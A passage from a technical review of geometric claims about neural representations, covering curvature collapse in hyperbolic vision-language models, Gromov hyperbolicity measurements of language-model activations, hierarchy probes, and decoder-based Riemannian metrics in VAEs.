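A half-space still excludes most mismatched images. In the released base-size HyCoCLIP, 99.6% of images lay in the cone of their own caption, and only 2.8% lay in the cone of a random caption. But a model can achieve this without learning which items are more general. In nearly flat space, an image at distance |y| from the origin lies in the half-space of a caption at distance |x| if |y| cos θ is greater than |x|, where θ is the angle between them. HyCoCLIP's captions have an average norm of 0.39 and its images 0.64, so at these norms an image lies in a caption's half-space if their directions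 are within about 53 degrees of each other. Training on matched pairs already brings the two closer together in direction. Low violation rates therefore show that the model matches images with captions and places images further from the origin, which is much less than learning a hierarchy.

The retrained HyCoCLIP with the lower curvature limit is an extreme case. Every image lay in the cone of its own caption, but also in the cone of the caption the auditors assigned to it at random, so the violation rate of zero is not evidence that the model had learned which captions describe which images.

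Kim and colleagues checked UNCHA, a 2026 model that uses the same cone formula, on a smaller scale and found that narrower cones did not work better. Its cropped regions had a median u of 0.39 to 0.41, higher than in any of the seven checkpoints, which gave them cones of about 30 degrees. Each cone should have contained the full image its crop came from, but none did.

### Why training lowers the curvature

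Lowering c can reduce the entailment loss without moving any point to a better place. For a caption with ρ = 0.6, c = 1 gives u = 0.6 and a cone with a half-angle of 19 degrees, so many images fall outside the cone. If c drops to 0.1, u falls to 0.19 and the half-angle grows to 90 degrees. Most of those images then fall inside the cone, although the model has learned nothing about which concepts are general.

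Kim and colleagues measured how strongly each part of the loss changed the curvature during training, in three runs each of MERU and HyCoCLIP. As the curvature parameter c fell from 1 to 0.1, the gradient of the entailment loss pushed the curvature down at every measured step. Even after multiplying by the loss's weight of 0.2, the median size of this gradient was 10 to 140 times that of the gradient from the contrastive loss, which matches images with captions.

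This makes the shortcut look like the whole explanation, but they also trained both models without the entailment loss, and the curvature still collapsed.

| Steps until c reached its minimum | With entailment loss | Without |
|---|---|---|
| MERU | 7,500 | 10,233 |
| HyCoCLIP | 7,250 | 9,833 |

The collapse also happens without the entailment loss, but more slowly. In the runs without it, u rose to about 1.6 or 1.7 in the first 2,000 steps, large enough for curvature to matter, and then shrank. It was about 0.34 after 11,000 steps and still falling, and two runs that continued to 40,000 steps ended near 0.10. Weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps a network's weights small, may account for part of the shrinking, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the contrastive loss.

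With the entailment loss included and the limit relaxed, the crops in HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP ended at u between 0.187 and 0.196, just below the point where cones saturate. One would expect the shortcut to stop helping there, since a cone cannot open beyond 90 degrees. However, all the models used the same K. Retraining with a different value would show whether the stopping point changes with K.

### Is there a hierarchy in the norms?

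A model in nearly flat space could still put general concepts near the origin and specific ones further out. Kim and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-100, an image dataset whose 100 classes belong to 20 broader classes. They counted how many classes lay further out than their broader class, then repeated the count with the pairs shuffled. If specific names lay further out for an irrelevant reason, such as their length, many shuffled pairs would be in the right order too.

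None of the released hyperbolic models did detectably better with the true pairs than with shuffled ones. The largest gap was about 5 percentage points, in favour of the shuffled pairs. Some of the retrained models showed a positive result, but it was never repeated across all three runs of a base-size model.

However, the test could easily miss a real but modest ordering. In simulations with a known amount of order, it had an 80% chance of detecting that order only when the true pairs beat the shuffled ones by about 13.5 points.

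Other tests did find some order. In MERU, specific classes tended to lie slightly further from the origin than the broader class they belonged to, after the auditors corrected for the length of the names. Captions of whole images also lay further out than phrases for regions of those images more often than they did after shuffling. But the norms of two embeddings added almost nothing to the angle between them as a way to predict whether they belonged together.

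Angles also explain an apparent success of these models. Distances between classes correlate better with WordNet distances in MERU than in CLIP (0.49 against 0.37). The auditors calculated these correlations from angles alone, and adding the difference in norms increased the explained share of variance by only 0.001. The hyperbolic models may well have organised their concepts better, but any improvement is in the directions of the vectors, which are equally available in flat space.

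### Taking the curvature out

If curvature contributes to the scores, removing it should lower them. Byrman, Das and colleagues (*How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?*, 2026) tested this on MERU, HyCoCLIP, PHyCLIP and ARGENT, each in two sizes. They trained the models on about 3 million captioned images, then removed the exponential map and used ordinary Euclidean distances between the encoder outputs. Average classification accuracy changed by at most 0.09 points and average retrieval by at most 0.23. For the base-size HyCoCLIP, accuracy went from 25.02% to 25.01%.

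Curvature could still help during training, even if it can be discarded afterwards. To test this, Byrman and colleagues trained a flat counterpart of each of the eight models from scratch, with the same data, losses and schedule. The flat versions had the better average in six of eight comparisons on classification and seven of eight on retrieval. On measures of how serious a model's mistakes are, judged by the WordNet hierarchy, the flat models won 30 comparisons, lost 9 and tied one. The results show that these models can score about as well without curvature, but not that flat space is better, because most of the differences were small and each model was trained only once.

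The flat models also placed each kind of text and image at the same average distance from the origin as the hyperbolic models did. An arrangement with general items near the centre and specific ones further out is therefore not evidence of a benefit from hyperbolic geometry, though papers often present it as one.

ARGENT's inclusion matters because Huynh and colleagues designed it to prevent cones from collapsing. Its loss leaves out the cone's width and penalises the angle by which the specific item departs from the outward direction. A second term, |x|² − log|x|, keeps norms from becoming very small or very large. In a smaller experiment, switching MERU to the new loss raised its hierarchy score from 73.5 to 95.5 out of 100. This score measures how well a model recognises which captions, at several levels of detail, describe an image. It uses the same angle that the new loss reduces, so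 some of the improvement is to be expected. Classification accuracy stayed about the same, at 20.6% against 20.8%.

Repairing the cones doesn't restore the curvature. The norm term is smallest at a norm of 0.71, which at c = 0.1 gives u = 0.22 and a distortion of less than 1%. Byrman and colleagues wrote their own version of ARGENT because no public code existed. In their version c also fell to 0.1, and removing the exponential map lowered the base-size model's accuracy only from 24.35% to 24.32%.

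### Hyperbolic language models

Both audits cover only vision-language models, and their results may not carry over to language models, which use different losses and often set the curvature differently. In HypLoRA, for example, the curvature is mostly constant, so it can't collapse during training, though the model could still end up in a nearly flat region if its norms were small. HypLoRA and a related method reportedly improve on the flat version of the same fine-tuning by up to 17.3%, but that figure doesn't measure u.

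Patil, Koutis and colleagues (2025) report large gains for their own model in *Hierarchical Mamba Meets Hyperbolic Geometry*. The model has 16 million parameters and embeds terms from WordNet and from databases of foods, diseases and clinical vocabulary. In one task, it has to infer indirect links, such as dog to vertebrate, after training on direct ones. On WordNet, the flat baseline had an F1 score of 0.65, while the versions in the Poincaré ball and the Lorentz model both scored 0.87. On the clinical vocabulary, the flat baseline scored 0.63 and both hyperbolic versions 0.92. These scores are averages over five runs.

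The hyperbolic versions were trained with two special losses, one that pulls related terms together and one that places parents closer to the origin than their children. Both losses could also be used in flat space. The paper doesn't report whether the flat baseline was trained with them, and no experiment separates the effect of the losses from that of the geometry.

It also doesn't give the final curvature, but it lists the distances among six sports terms, which allow a rough check. In the Poincaré version, "skating" and "rowing" are each 1.48 from the origin and 2.36 apart. Two points at right angles at that radius would be 2.09 apart in flat space and 2.36 apart in a space of curvature −1, the value at which training started. All 15 pairwise distances are within 0.07 of the right-angle prediction for curvature −1. No flat arrangement, in any number of dimensions, could reproduce both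 these distances and the distances from the origin.

On this evidence, Hierarchical Mamba places its points where curvature matters, unlike the vision-language models. The most specific terms in the Poincaré version have a u of about 4.7, and a circle of that radius is more than twice as long as it would be in flat space.

It is less clear that the curvature helps. Because all the terms are roughly at right angles to one another, their distances reflect depth but hardly distinguish one branch from another. For example, "skateboarding" is 3.12 from its parent, "skating", and 3.10 from "rowing". The Lorentz version keeps its points much closer to the origin, with a u of at most 0.9 for the same terms and a distortion of about 11%. If strong curvature explained the gain over the flat baseline, we would expect the Poincaré version to score higher than the Lorentz version, but their scores are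 nearly equal.

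## Are the states of ordinary language models arranged like a tree?

Ordinary language models have flat representation spaces, but the distances between their activations could still resemble distances in a tree. Several papers report that they do. If so, hyperbolic tools might suit these models, because trees fit into hyperbolic space with little distortion. The papers rely on a statistic called Gromov hyperbolicity, which measures how far the distances within a set of points depart from those in a tree. A low value does not mean that the space is intrinsically curved, or that the points lie on a bent curve or surface.

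### The four-point rule

There are three ways to split four points a, b, c and d into two pairs, and each gives a sum of two distances:

s₁ = d(a,b) + d(c,d)

s₂ = d(a,c) + d(b,d)

s₃ = d(a,d) + d(b,c)

The four-point value δ is half the difference between the largest sum and the second largest. The Gromov hyperbolicity of a set is the largest δ of any four of its points.

Suppose "poodle" and "beagle" are one step below "dog", "tabby" and "Siamese" are one step below "cat", and "dog" and "cat" are one step below "animal". The two dogs are 2 steps apart, as are the two cats, so those distances add up to 4. Each dog is 4 steps from each cat, so the other two sums are both 8. Because the two largest sums are equal, δ is zero, as it is for any four points in any tree. In a square with sides of 1, the diagonals add up to 2.83 and each pair of opposite sides adds up to 2, so δ is 0.41.

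Doubling every distance in a set of points doubles δ, so researchers divide δ by the diameter, the largest of those distances. Some papers report δ/diameter and others 2δ/diameter.

| Points | How distances are measured | δ/diameter | 2δ/diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any tree | Along the branches | 0 | 0 |
| Corners of a square | Straight lines | 0.293 | 0.586 |
| Four evenly spaced points on a sphere's equator | Along the surface | 0.5 | 1 |

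With straight-line distances in flat space, four points at the corners of a square have the largest possible δ for their diameter. This follows from Ptolemy's inequality, which holds in any number of dimensions. Let p and q be the two distances in the largest sum, and S the second-largest sum. By the inequality, pq is at most the sum of two products, one for each of the other two pairs of distances. Each pair sums to at most S, so each product is at most S²/4, and S is at least √(2pq). If p and q both equal the diameter D, the gap between the two largest sums is at most 2D − √2 D, or 0.586D, and δ is at most 0.293D. If p and q differ, δ can't be higher, because S is also at least as large as either of them by the triangle inequality.

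The points on the equator are the worst case for any kind of distance. *Hyperbolicity, slimness, and minsize, on average* (Gilbert and Yim, 2024) gives the same limit of half the diameter for graphs.

Checking every set of four among n points takes on the order of n⁴ steps. *Manify* (2025), a software library for non-Euclidean representations, can reduce this by fixing one of the four points or by sampling sets at random. Either method can miss the worst set and so give too low a value.

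### Low scores for token embeddings

In their survey, Patil and colleagues cite δ values of about 0.08 to 0.12 for token embeddings as evidence that hyperbolic geometry suits language models. These figures appear to come from *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced HypLoRA. In that paper, Yang and colleagues treated each prompt as a set of points, one per token, and averaged 2δ/diameter over the prompts in four collections of maths problems. The averages were 0.06 to 0.08 for LLaMA3-8B, 0.08 to 0.10 for two older LLaMA models and 0.11 to 0.12 for Gemma-7B.

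A workshop version by Yang, Feng and colleagues (2024), *Enhancing LLM Complex Reasoning Capability through Hyperbolic Geometry*, also measured the last layer. Its scores were higher, from 0.23 to 0.34, and rose slightly with problem difficulty. Yang and colleagues suggest that models maintain hierarchical structure less well on hard problems. Prompt length could produce the same trend, because a longer prompt contains more sets of four points and the statistic is the worst value among all the sets.

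Both papers compare these scores with 0 for a tree and 0.99 for a sphere. The sphere's score is not directly comparable because it uses distances along the surface, while the activations' scores use straight-line distances. Scores based on straight-line distances cannot exceed 0.586, so 0.34 is more than halfway up the available range. The workshop version also gives a score of 0.14 for points sampled from hyperbolic space, which researchers use to represent trees. Token embeddings scored as more tree-like than those points, which suggests that something other than hierarchy can lower the score.

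### An atlas with impossible values

The largest such survey is *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), by a different group, Yang, Hu and colleagues. It covers ten open-weight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek families. The prompts are maths problems (MATH500), programming tasks (HumanEval), sentences with ambiguous pronouns (WinoGrande) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). For each prompt and layer, they sampled 2,000 sets of four token activations and computed δ/diameter from Euclidean distances. They made 818,904 measurements in total, one for each of 2,748 prompts at each of the ten models' 298 layers.

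The table shows medians for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, with the last layer of a version trained for programming in the final column.

| Prompts | Embedding layer | Middle layers | Last layer | Last layer, coder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.860 | 0.996 | 0.549 | 0.474 |
| HumanEval | 0.905 | 0.995 | 0.676 | 0.438 |
| WinoGrande | 0.895 | 0.995 | 0.648 | 0.484 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.310 | 0.996 | 0.604 | 0.472 |

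Every model showed the drop from the middle layers to the last. Among the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, last-layer medians ranged from 0.405 to 0.694. Model size made little difference, and training for maths did not lower the score on maths problems. The atlas suggests that middle layers represent many kinds of relation at once and that the last layers compress them into a simpler, more tree-like pattern.

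These values cannot have come from the formula in the paper. With Euclidean distances, δ/diameter can be at most 0.293, but every median and quartile in the atlas's tables is higher, the lowest being 0.296. The middle-layer values also exceed 0.5, the maximum for distances of any kind.

Neither obvious correction fully explains the numbers on its own. If the atlas reports 2δ/diameter, the maximum possible value rises to 0.586, still too low for the middle layers and many last-layer medians. Using squared distances would raise it only to 0.5. Both changes together would allow values up to 1, but the paper describes neither. It gives no further detail of the calculation and links to no code. It mentions a control with randomly initialised weights but doesn't give the results.

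The scores also conflict with earlier ones. The workshop paper reported 0.23 to 0.26 for the last layer of LLaMA3-8B, while the atlas's values for Llama-3-8B-Instruct would be 0.81 to 0.90 on the same scale. The prompts differ, and one model was further trained to follow instructions, but neither difference could raise a score above the ceiling.

Some statistic of the distances between activations still changes sharply with depth and differs between models. The best-supported difference is between the base and coder versions of Qwen. In a follow-up with 50 HumanEval prompts, the coder version scored lower on all 50 prompts and on 45 of the 50 pieces of generated code. The gap for generated code persisted under three other distance measures. If the unknown calculation ranks sets of points in the same order as δ, these comparisons are still valid and only the scale is wrong. Nobody can check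 this without the code for that calculation, so the atlas does not establish that last layers are tree-like or that middle layers are not.

### Why structureless points can look like a tree

Even a correctly calculated δ can mislead, because points with no structure can score close to zero. Suppose we draw points in 4,096 dimensions, with each coordinate drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The distance between two points averages 90.5, with a standard deviation of only 1, so the distances are nearly equal. If they were exactly equal, the three sums would be equal too and δ would be zero. Points are also equally far apart in a star-shaped tree, where branches of the same length connect every point to one centre. Such a tree has no levels between the centre and the points, so it doesn't show which concepts belong together.

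If the distances are only nearly equal, δ is still small. When every distance is within ε of the same value, each sum of two distances is within 2ε of twice that value, so δ is at most 2ε. *Gromov Hyperbolicity, Geodesic Defect, and Apparent Pairs in Vietoris-Rips Filtrations* (2021) proves more generally that similar sets of distances have similar δ.

For the random points, 2δ/diameter is about 0.01 for a typical set of four points, and the largest value among 1,000 sampled sets is about 0.04. LLaMA3-8B's token embeddings, which also have 4,096 dimensions, have values of 0.06 to 0.08. Random points in roughly 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions would give similar values. The last-layer activations have values of 0.23 or more, so they are less tree-like than the random points.

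The confound is well known outside language modelling. *The Remarkable Simplicity of Very High Dimensional Data* (2008) describes how high-dimensional data trivially satisfy the rules of a hierarchy because their distances become nearly equal. Gilbert and Yim use Gaussian points as an example and warn against concluding from a small δ that points come from a hyperbolic space. They also show that the same problem occurs in large random networks where every node has the same number of links. The average four-point value stays small in these networks, even though the triangles formed by shortest paths are fat, while such triangles in a tree have no interior.

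To check the method in the HypLoRA paper, Yang and colleagues used a small neural network to embed graphs with known δ, and found that graphs with lower δ tended to give embeddings with lower δ. This shows that trees tend to score low, but it doesn't rule out low scores for data without a tree structure. They give reference values for graphs and a sphere, but not for a control set of random vectors with the same number of dimensions and the same lengths as the real embeddings.

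Outliers can also lower the score, because a single distant point sets the diameter for the whole set. For example, if we add a fifth point 100 units above the centre of the unit square, δ stays at 0.41 but the diameter rises from 1.41 to 100. δ/diameter then falls from 0.293 to 0.004, although the square is no more tree-like than before. In many transformers, the first token has an activation vector many times longer than the others through most of the middle layers. By the atlas's formula, such layers should score close to 0, yet the atlas reports scores close to 1 for the middle layers. The test would be more robust if it left out such tokens or reported δ and the diameter separately.

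### Word frequency and distance from the origin

General concepts tend to lie near the centre of hyperbolic embeddings. In the HypLoRA paper, Yang and colleagues found a similar order in the lengths of ordinary token embeddings, which is a second piece of evidence.

| Average length of the embedding | LLaMA3-8B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Function words ("to", "that") | 0.353 | 1.027 |
| Question and quantity words ("how", "many") | 0.456 | 1.429 |
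| Category nouns ("animal", "fruit") | 0.499 | 1.494 |
| Specific words ("dog", "apple") | 0.569 | 1.501 |

Most of the variation is between function words and nouns, but a function word such as "to" is not a more general term for a noun such as "dog". Evidence of hierarchy would have to come from the difference between category nouns and specific words, which almost vanishes in LLaMA-13B. Even in LLaMA3-8B, the two groups overlap, and the category nouns are about three times as frequent as the specific words.

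Word frequency alone may explain the order. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter embeddings, and argues that these embeddings settle first because training updates them more often. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their finding is correlational. Comparing category nouns with equally frequent specific words would help separate the effects of frequency and hierarchy.

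*The structure of the token space for large language models* (2024) estimates the Ricci scalar curvature of the token embeddings in GPT2, LLEMMA7B and MISTRAL7B and finds it to be significantly negative, which is evidence of intrinsic curvature. Scalar curvature describes how the volume of a small region differs from its volume in flat space. Negative curvature is a local property that a saddle also has, so it doesn't show that the tokens form a hierarchy. The paper also concludes that the embeddings are made up of smooth pieces rather than a single smooth surface.

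### Probes for trees

The distance between two raw activations reflects everything they encode, from spelling to topic. Researchers can test for a particular tree with a probe that selects the relevant directions before measuring distances. In 2019 Hewitt and Manning trained such a probe on BERT, an early language model from Google. The probe multiplies each word's activation by a learned matrix B, so that the squared distance between two words, |B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|², approximates the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree.

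*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021) replaced the Euclidean probe with one that maps activations into a 64-dimensional Poincaré ball. The new probe uses only two matrices, to limit how much grammar it can learn by itself. The tests include embeddings from which no probe should be able to recover a grammatical tree. The paper argues that the hyperbolic probe recovers deeper syntax than the Euclidean one. The probe's output space has intrinsic negative curvature, but BERT's own representation space is still flat.

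The flat probe can work because it uses squared distances, which can reproduce any tree exactly in flat space. Ordinary distances fail even for a parent with three children. To build the exact version, we can give each branch of the tree its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and represent each item by the sum of the unit vectors on its path from the root. The path to "poodle" might be animal + dog + poodle, and the path to "cat" animal + cat. Their difference is dog + poodle − cat, which has a squared length of 3, matching the 3 steps between them in the tree. This needs one dimension per branch, which is feasible for the tree of a single sentence.

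More recently, *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning* compared hyperbolic and Euclidean probes on logic puzzles, in a DeepSeek-R1 model trained for reasoning and an ordinary Qwen2.5 model. The hyperbolic probes did well at all layers. The Euclidean probes became substantially worse by the last layer in the reasoning model, but not in the ordinary model.

*What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason*, a blog post about what appears to be the same experiment, says that the models have 7 billion parameters, the probes reduce 3,584 dimensions to 5, and the 1,000 puzzles form linear chains of one to five steps. A chain fits on a straight line without distortion, so the extra room in hyperbolic space cannot be what helped the hyperbolic probe. That probe also passes the activations through a nonlinear map, which might work better on very long or uneven vectors. A flat probe with a similar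 nonlinear map would be a fairer comparison. The post attributes the difference between the two models to reasoning training, but DeepSeek built its model on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the models also differ in how much mathematics they were trained on before the reasoning training.

### Hierarchy as right angles

Park and co-workers' theory of how ordinary language models store hierarchies needs no curvature. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) summarises it as an extension of the linear representation hypothesis in which orthogonality encodes semantic hierarchy. In this theory, the vector for "dog" is the vector for "animal" plus an offset at right angles to it. Changing "dog" to "cat" then leaves the "animal" component unchanged, as it should, because both are equally animals. Several alternatives at the same level, such as "mammal", "bird" and "fish",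 form the corners of a simplex (a triangle for three items, a tetrahedron for four).

Whether two vectors are at right angles depends on the inner product. Park and co-workers use the causal inner product, xᵀΣ⁻¹y, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the model's unembedding vectors. Σ is the same at every point, so the metric is flat.

A hierarchy stored in this way doesn't always have a low δ. In a chain of ten concepts, where each is a kind of the one before and every step is at right angles to the others, items k steps apart have a Euclidean distance of √k. For the items at positions 0, 4, 5 and 9, the three sums are 4, 4.47 and 4, so 2δ/diameter is 0.16. A perfect hierarchy can therefore score worse than random points in 4,096 dimensions, which score about 0.04.

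*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) tested the theory on language families in models including Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-4B. As the theory predicts, the vectors for the Germanic languages formed an approximate simplex under the causal inner product, and this simplex was roughly at right angles to the direction for the family as a whole.

But orthogonality alone is weak evidence of a hierarchy, because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway (in 4,096 dimensions, their cosine is typically within about 0.02 of zero). A few random points in high dimensions also form a nearly regular simplex. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) derives the tendency of semantically unrelated concepts to be almost orthogonal in language models from a model of how they learn.

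The way researchers compute the parent's vector matters too. If they average the children's vectors, the predicted right angle appears automatically whenever those vectors are orthogonal and equal in length, so even unrelated words such as "teapot", "Tuesday" and "gravel" would pass the test. The test is much harder to pass if researchers estimate the parent's vector independently, because the offset from one vector to an unrelated vector of equal length makes an angle of 135 degrees with the first, rather than the predicted 90.

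In the language study, the distances between languages also reflected how similar the languages are. Random vectors would not produce this result, because they would be almost equally far apart. This supports the claim that the geometry carries information about language families, although graded similarity is different from membership of a category.

Training can also produce simplices without a hierarchy. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* describes earlier work on neural collapse, in which a classifier's last layer moves each category towards one corner of a simplex. It also describes later work that treated next-word prediction as classification and found similar structure in language models. This collapse would also lower δ in the last layers, because the corners of a regular simplex are all equally far apart.

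Genuine hierarchical structure may come from the training text. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the geometry to which words appear together. If so, a model could acquire the arrangement by learning which words are likely, whether or not its later layers use it to reason about categories. Researchers could test whether the model uses it by replacing the "animal" component of "dog" with the one for "plant" and leaving the offset unchanged. If the model does use it, its answers to questions about animals in general, such as whether a dog can move, should change, while what distinguishes a dog from a cat should stay the same.

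## What does a learned Riemannian metric measure?

A learned Riemannian metric measures how much a step in a network's representation space changes something else, such as the image a generator produces. Its distances therefore differ from the Euclidean distances used in most of the last section's measurements. Researchers compute these metrics after training. They first applied them to image generators and later to language models, where one paper takes the resulting distances as evidence that activation spaces are not linear.

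### Lengths measured through a decoder

A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns a compressed description of its data. An encoder network turns each data point, such as a photograph, into a short vector z, which is a point in a latent space. A decoder network f turns z back into an approximation of the original. In *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017) compressed photographs of faces from 12,288 numbers each to 32.

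Suppose we take a small step dz in the latent space. The decoder's output changes by approximately J dz, where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at z. The squared length of this change is

|J dz|² = dzᵀ JᵀJ dz

Measuring latent steps by their effect on the output therefore means using the Riemannian metric G = JᵀJ, which is the pullback metric from the first section applied to a decoder.

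Latitude and longitude work the same way if we treat them as latent coordinates and the globe as the output. One degree of longitude is 111 km at the equator but only 56 km at 60 degrees north. Two cities at 60 degrees north, separated by 90 degrees of longitude, are about 5,000 km apart along their shared line of latitude, which is straight on the map. The geodesic passes further north and is about 4,600 km long.

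A metric can vary from point to point without being curved. In polar coordinates on a flat plane, for example, G varies because the same small change of angle moves a point more when it is further from the centre. G can also be the same everywhere when the decoder's surface bends, as with the rolled sheet of paper in the first section. A metric has zero intrinsic curvature if, around each point, some choice of coordinates makes G constant, so a plot of how G varies isn't enough to tell whether the metric is curved.

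### Finding the shortest path

The length of a path doesn't depend on how fast we travel along it, so many descriptions of the same path have the same length. To remove this ambiguity, researchers usually minimise the energy of the path instead:

E(γ) = ½ ∫₀¹ γ′(t)ᵀ G(γ(t)) γ′(t) dt

For a path of length L, the energy is at least L²/2, and it equals L²/2 only at constant speed. Minimising the energy therefore gives a short path with evenly spaced points.

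In practice, Shao and colleagues replace the path with a chain of points z₀, z₁, …, z_T. With δt = 1/T, the energy becomes

E = (1/2δt) Σ |f(zᵢ₊₁) − f(zᵢ)|²

They start from a straight line in the latent space, hold the two ends fixed and move the other points by gradient descent. The gradient at zᵢ is

−(1/δt) Jᵀ ( f(zᵢ₊₁) − 2f(zᵢ) + f(zᵢ₋₁) )

The vector in brackets points from the decoded position of zᵢ towards the midpoint of its two decoded neighbours. Multiplying by Jᵀ removes the part of it perpendicular to the decoder's surface. The chain tightens like a rubber band stretched over the surface, and may settle on a path that is only locally shortest. The method doesn't need second derivatives of the decoder, which would take a lot of computation.

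To check this, they trained a VAE on points from a saddle-shaped surface, which has negative intrinsic curvature. The geodesic between two distant points was about 35% shorter than the path decoded from a straight line in latent space.

### Making empty regions expensive

With the metric JᵀJ alone, a geodesic may run through regions where the model had no training data. A decoder produces an output for every z, and if that output changes slowly in an empty region, paths through the region are short under this metric.

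Many decoders also give a standard deviation σ(z) for each output number, as well as a mean μ(z). The output is then μ(z) + σ(z)ε, where ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Arvanitidis, Georgiev and Schölkopf (2021), in *A prior-based approximate latent Riemannian metric*, describe the usual way to include this uncertainty. For a given draw of the noise, the matrix of derivatives is J_μ + diag(ε)J_σ. If we multiply it by its transpose and average over the noise, the cross terms vanish, leaving

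G = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ

The second term depends on how quickly the uncertainty changes, so a path gets longer both when it moves from a well-sampled region into an uncertain one and when it moves back. For example, suppose the output has 100 numbers, and σ rises from 0.1 near the data to 2.1 in the gap between two clusters. Each side of the gap then adds at least 2√100 = 20 to the length, so any path across the gap is at least 40 long.

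This works only if σ rises away from the data, but an ordinary neural network may not extrapolate that way. One solution is to model 1/σ² as a sum of bumps centred on the data, which falls towards zero away from the data, so σ rises.

As a cheaper alternative, Arvanitidis and colleagues propose a density metric, which makes steps short where data are common:

G(z) = (α ν(z) + β)^(−2/d) I

where ν(z) is a learned estimate of how densely the encoded data fill the neighbourhood of z, d is the number of latent dimensions, and α and β are positive constants. At a given point, steps are equally long in every direction. The effect of density weakens as dimensions are added. If β is negligible, a hundredfold increase in density makes steps 10 times shorter in two dimensions, but only 1.6 times shorter in ten.

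Density and pullback metrics can send paths in opposite directions. In one experiment, Arvanitidis and colleagues added a ball of extra points to the middle of a wavy surface. The density metric drew paths towards the ball because the extra points raised the density, while the pullback metric pushed paths away because they also raised the decoder's uncertainty. Paths under both metrics usually avoid empty regions because researchers design the metrics that way. A geodesic that curves around a gap in a language model's activations may therefore reflect only which prompts the researchers collected.

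### Little curvature in image models

In 2017, Shao and colleagues applied the basic metric, without the uncertainty term, to VAEs trained on images of celebrity faces or house numbers. The geodesics were only slightly shorter than the paths decoded from straight lines in latent space, and images along the two kinds of path looked much alike. The researchers concluded that the decoders' surfaces were nonlinear but had surprisingly little curvature.

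They also tested whether the distances between 400 faces fit into flat space. If the distances fit, the matrix −½HDH has no negative eigenvalues, where D is the table of squared distances and H is the matrix that subtracts the average. Straight-line latent distances gave exactly 32 positive eigenvalues and no negative ones, as expected with 32 latent dimensions. Geodesic distances gave some negative eigenvalues, but they were tiny compared with the positive ones.

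Loops can produce negative eigenvalues even without intrinsic curvature. A circle has no intrinsic curvature, but for the seven days of the week, with distances measured around the circle in days, the largest eigenvalue is 8.4 and the lowest is −1.8. The latent spaces of these VAEs have no loops, so this doesn't undermine the 2017 result, but it would matter when applying the test to rings in a language model.

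The result covers only one small architecture and two datasets, and Shao and colleagues called for tests on others. But it shows that a deep nonlinear network can learn a surface on which straight lines in latent space are nearly geodesics.

### What survives retraining

If we train the same VAE twice from different random starting points, it may place the same data at quite different latent coordinates. Euclidean distances in the latent space then change too, so they depend as much on the training run as on the data. *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy et al., 2025) proves that distances measured through the decoder don't have this problem.

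Suppose the second model's coordinates are A(z), where A is a smooth, invertible relabelling of the first model's. To produce the same outputs, the second decoder must be f∘A⁻¹, whose matrix of derivatives is J J_A⁻¹. A step dz in the first latent space corresponds to J_A dz in the second. The change in the output is therefore

J J_A⁻¹ J_A dz = J dz

which is the same as before. Since every small step keeps its length, so do whole paths, along with angles, volumes, geodesics and intrinsic curvature. In the same way, two map projections put London and New York at different coordinates without changing the distance between the cities.

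A quantity is identifiable if the data determine it uniquely. Syrota and colleagues show that Euclidean latent distances can be identifiable only if the decoder's surface is flat. They also prove that geodesic distances are identifiable, assuming that retrained models cover the same surface and that the decoder never maps two latent points to the same output. Ordinary VAEs can violate the second assumption.

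To see how much this matters in practice, they trained 30 models from different starting points and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of images in each. Relative to their average, geodesic distances varied less across models than Euclidean distances did. This held for a model of handwritten digits that met all the conditions and for an ordinary VAE of celebrity faces that might not have met them (t-statistics of −8.6 and −22.3, respectively).

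The theorem assumes a fixed output space. For a VAE trained on a language model's activations, that space is the space of activations. Training the VAE again should give similar geodesic distances, but training the language model again would give different activations. Even a reproducible distance may have no effect on what the language model does.

### The choice of target metric

The formula JᵀJ assumes that Euclidean distance is the right measure of changes in the output. With another metric M on the output space, the pullback becomes JᵀMJ, and the geodesics may change. Syrota and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that most data come with units of measurement, which make it easier to choose M. Activations have no such units. For queries and keys, even a large change in relative lengths may leave the model's behaviour unchanged, as the first section explained.

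*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the path between two images depends on M. It compares paths computed with the same image generator under four metrics. Straight lines in latent space produced unnatural distortions. Euclidean distance between pixels gave incoherent blends of the two images. Distances between the internal features of an ordinary image classifier worked better, but the images still faded or changed abruptly. The smoothest paths came from the features of a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network.

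The metric also determines which of two altered images is closer to the original. The aim in the next comparison was to change an animal photograph just enough that a classifier assigned it to another species. REVISE, an earlier method, penalises pixel distance.

| Distance from the original | REVISE | Geodesics under the robust metric |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.73 | 1.14 |
| Ordinary classifier features | 1.08 | 0.53 |
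| Robust classifier features | 2.70 | 0.31 |

REVISE made the smaller change by pixel distance, but Zaher and colleagues judged its results to be adversarial examples rather than meaningful changes to the animal. They measured the feature distances with networks that were not used to produce the images. Even so, a method that optimises a robust metric has an advantage when its results are scored with another robust metric.

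### Changes in the output probabilities

For a language model, a natural choice is to measure how much a small step dh in the activation changes the next-token probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is approximately ½ dhᵀG dh for such a step, where G is the Fisher metric.

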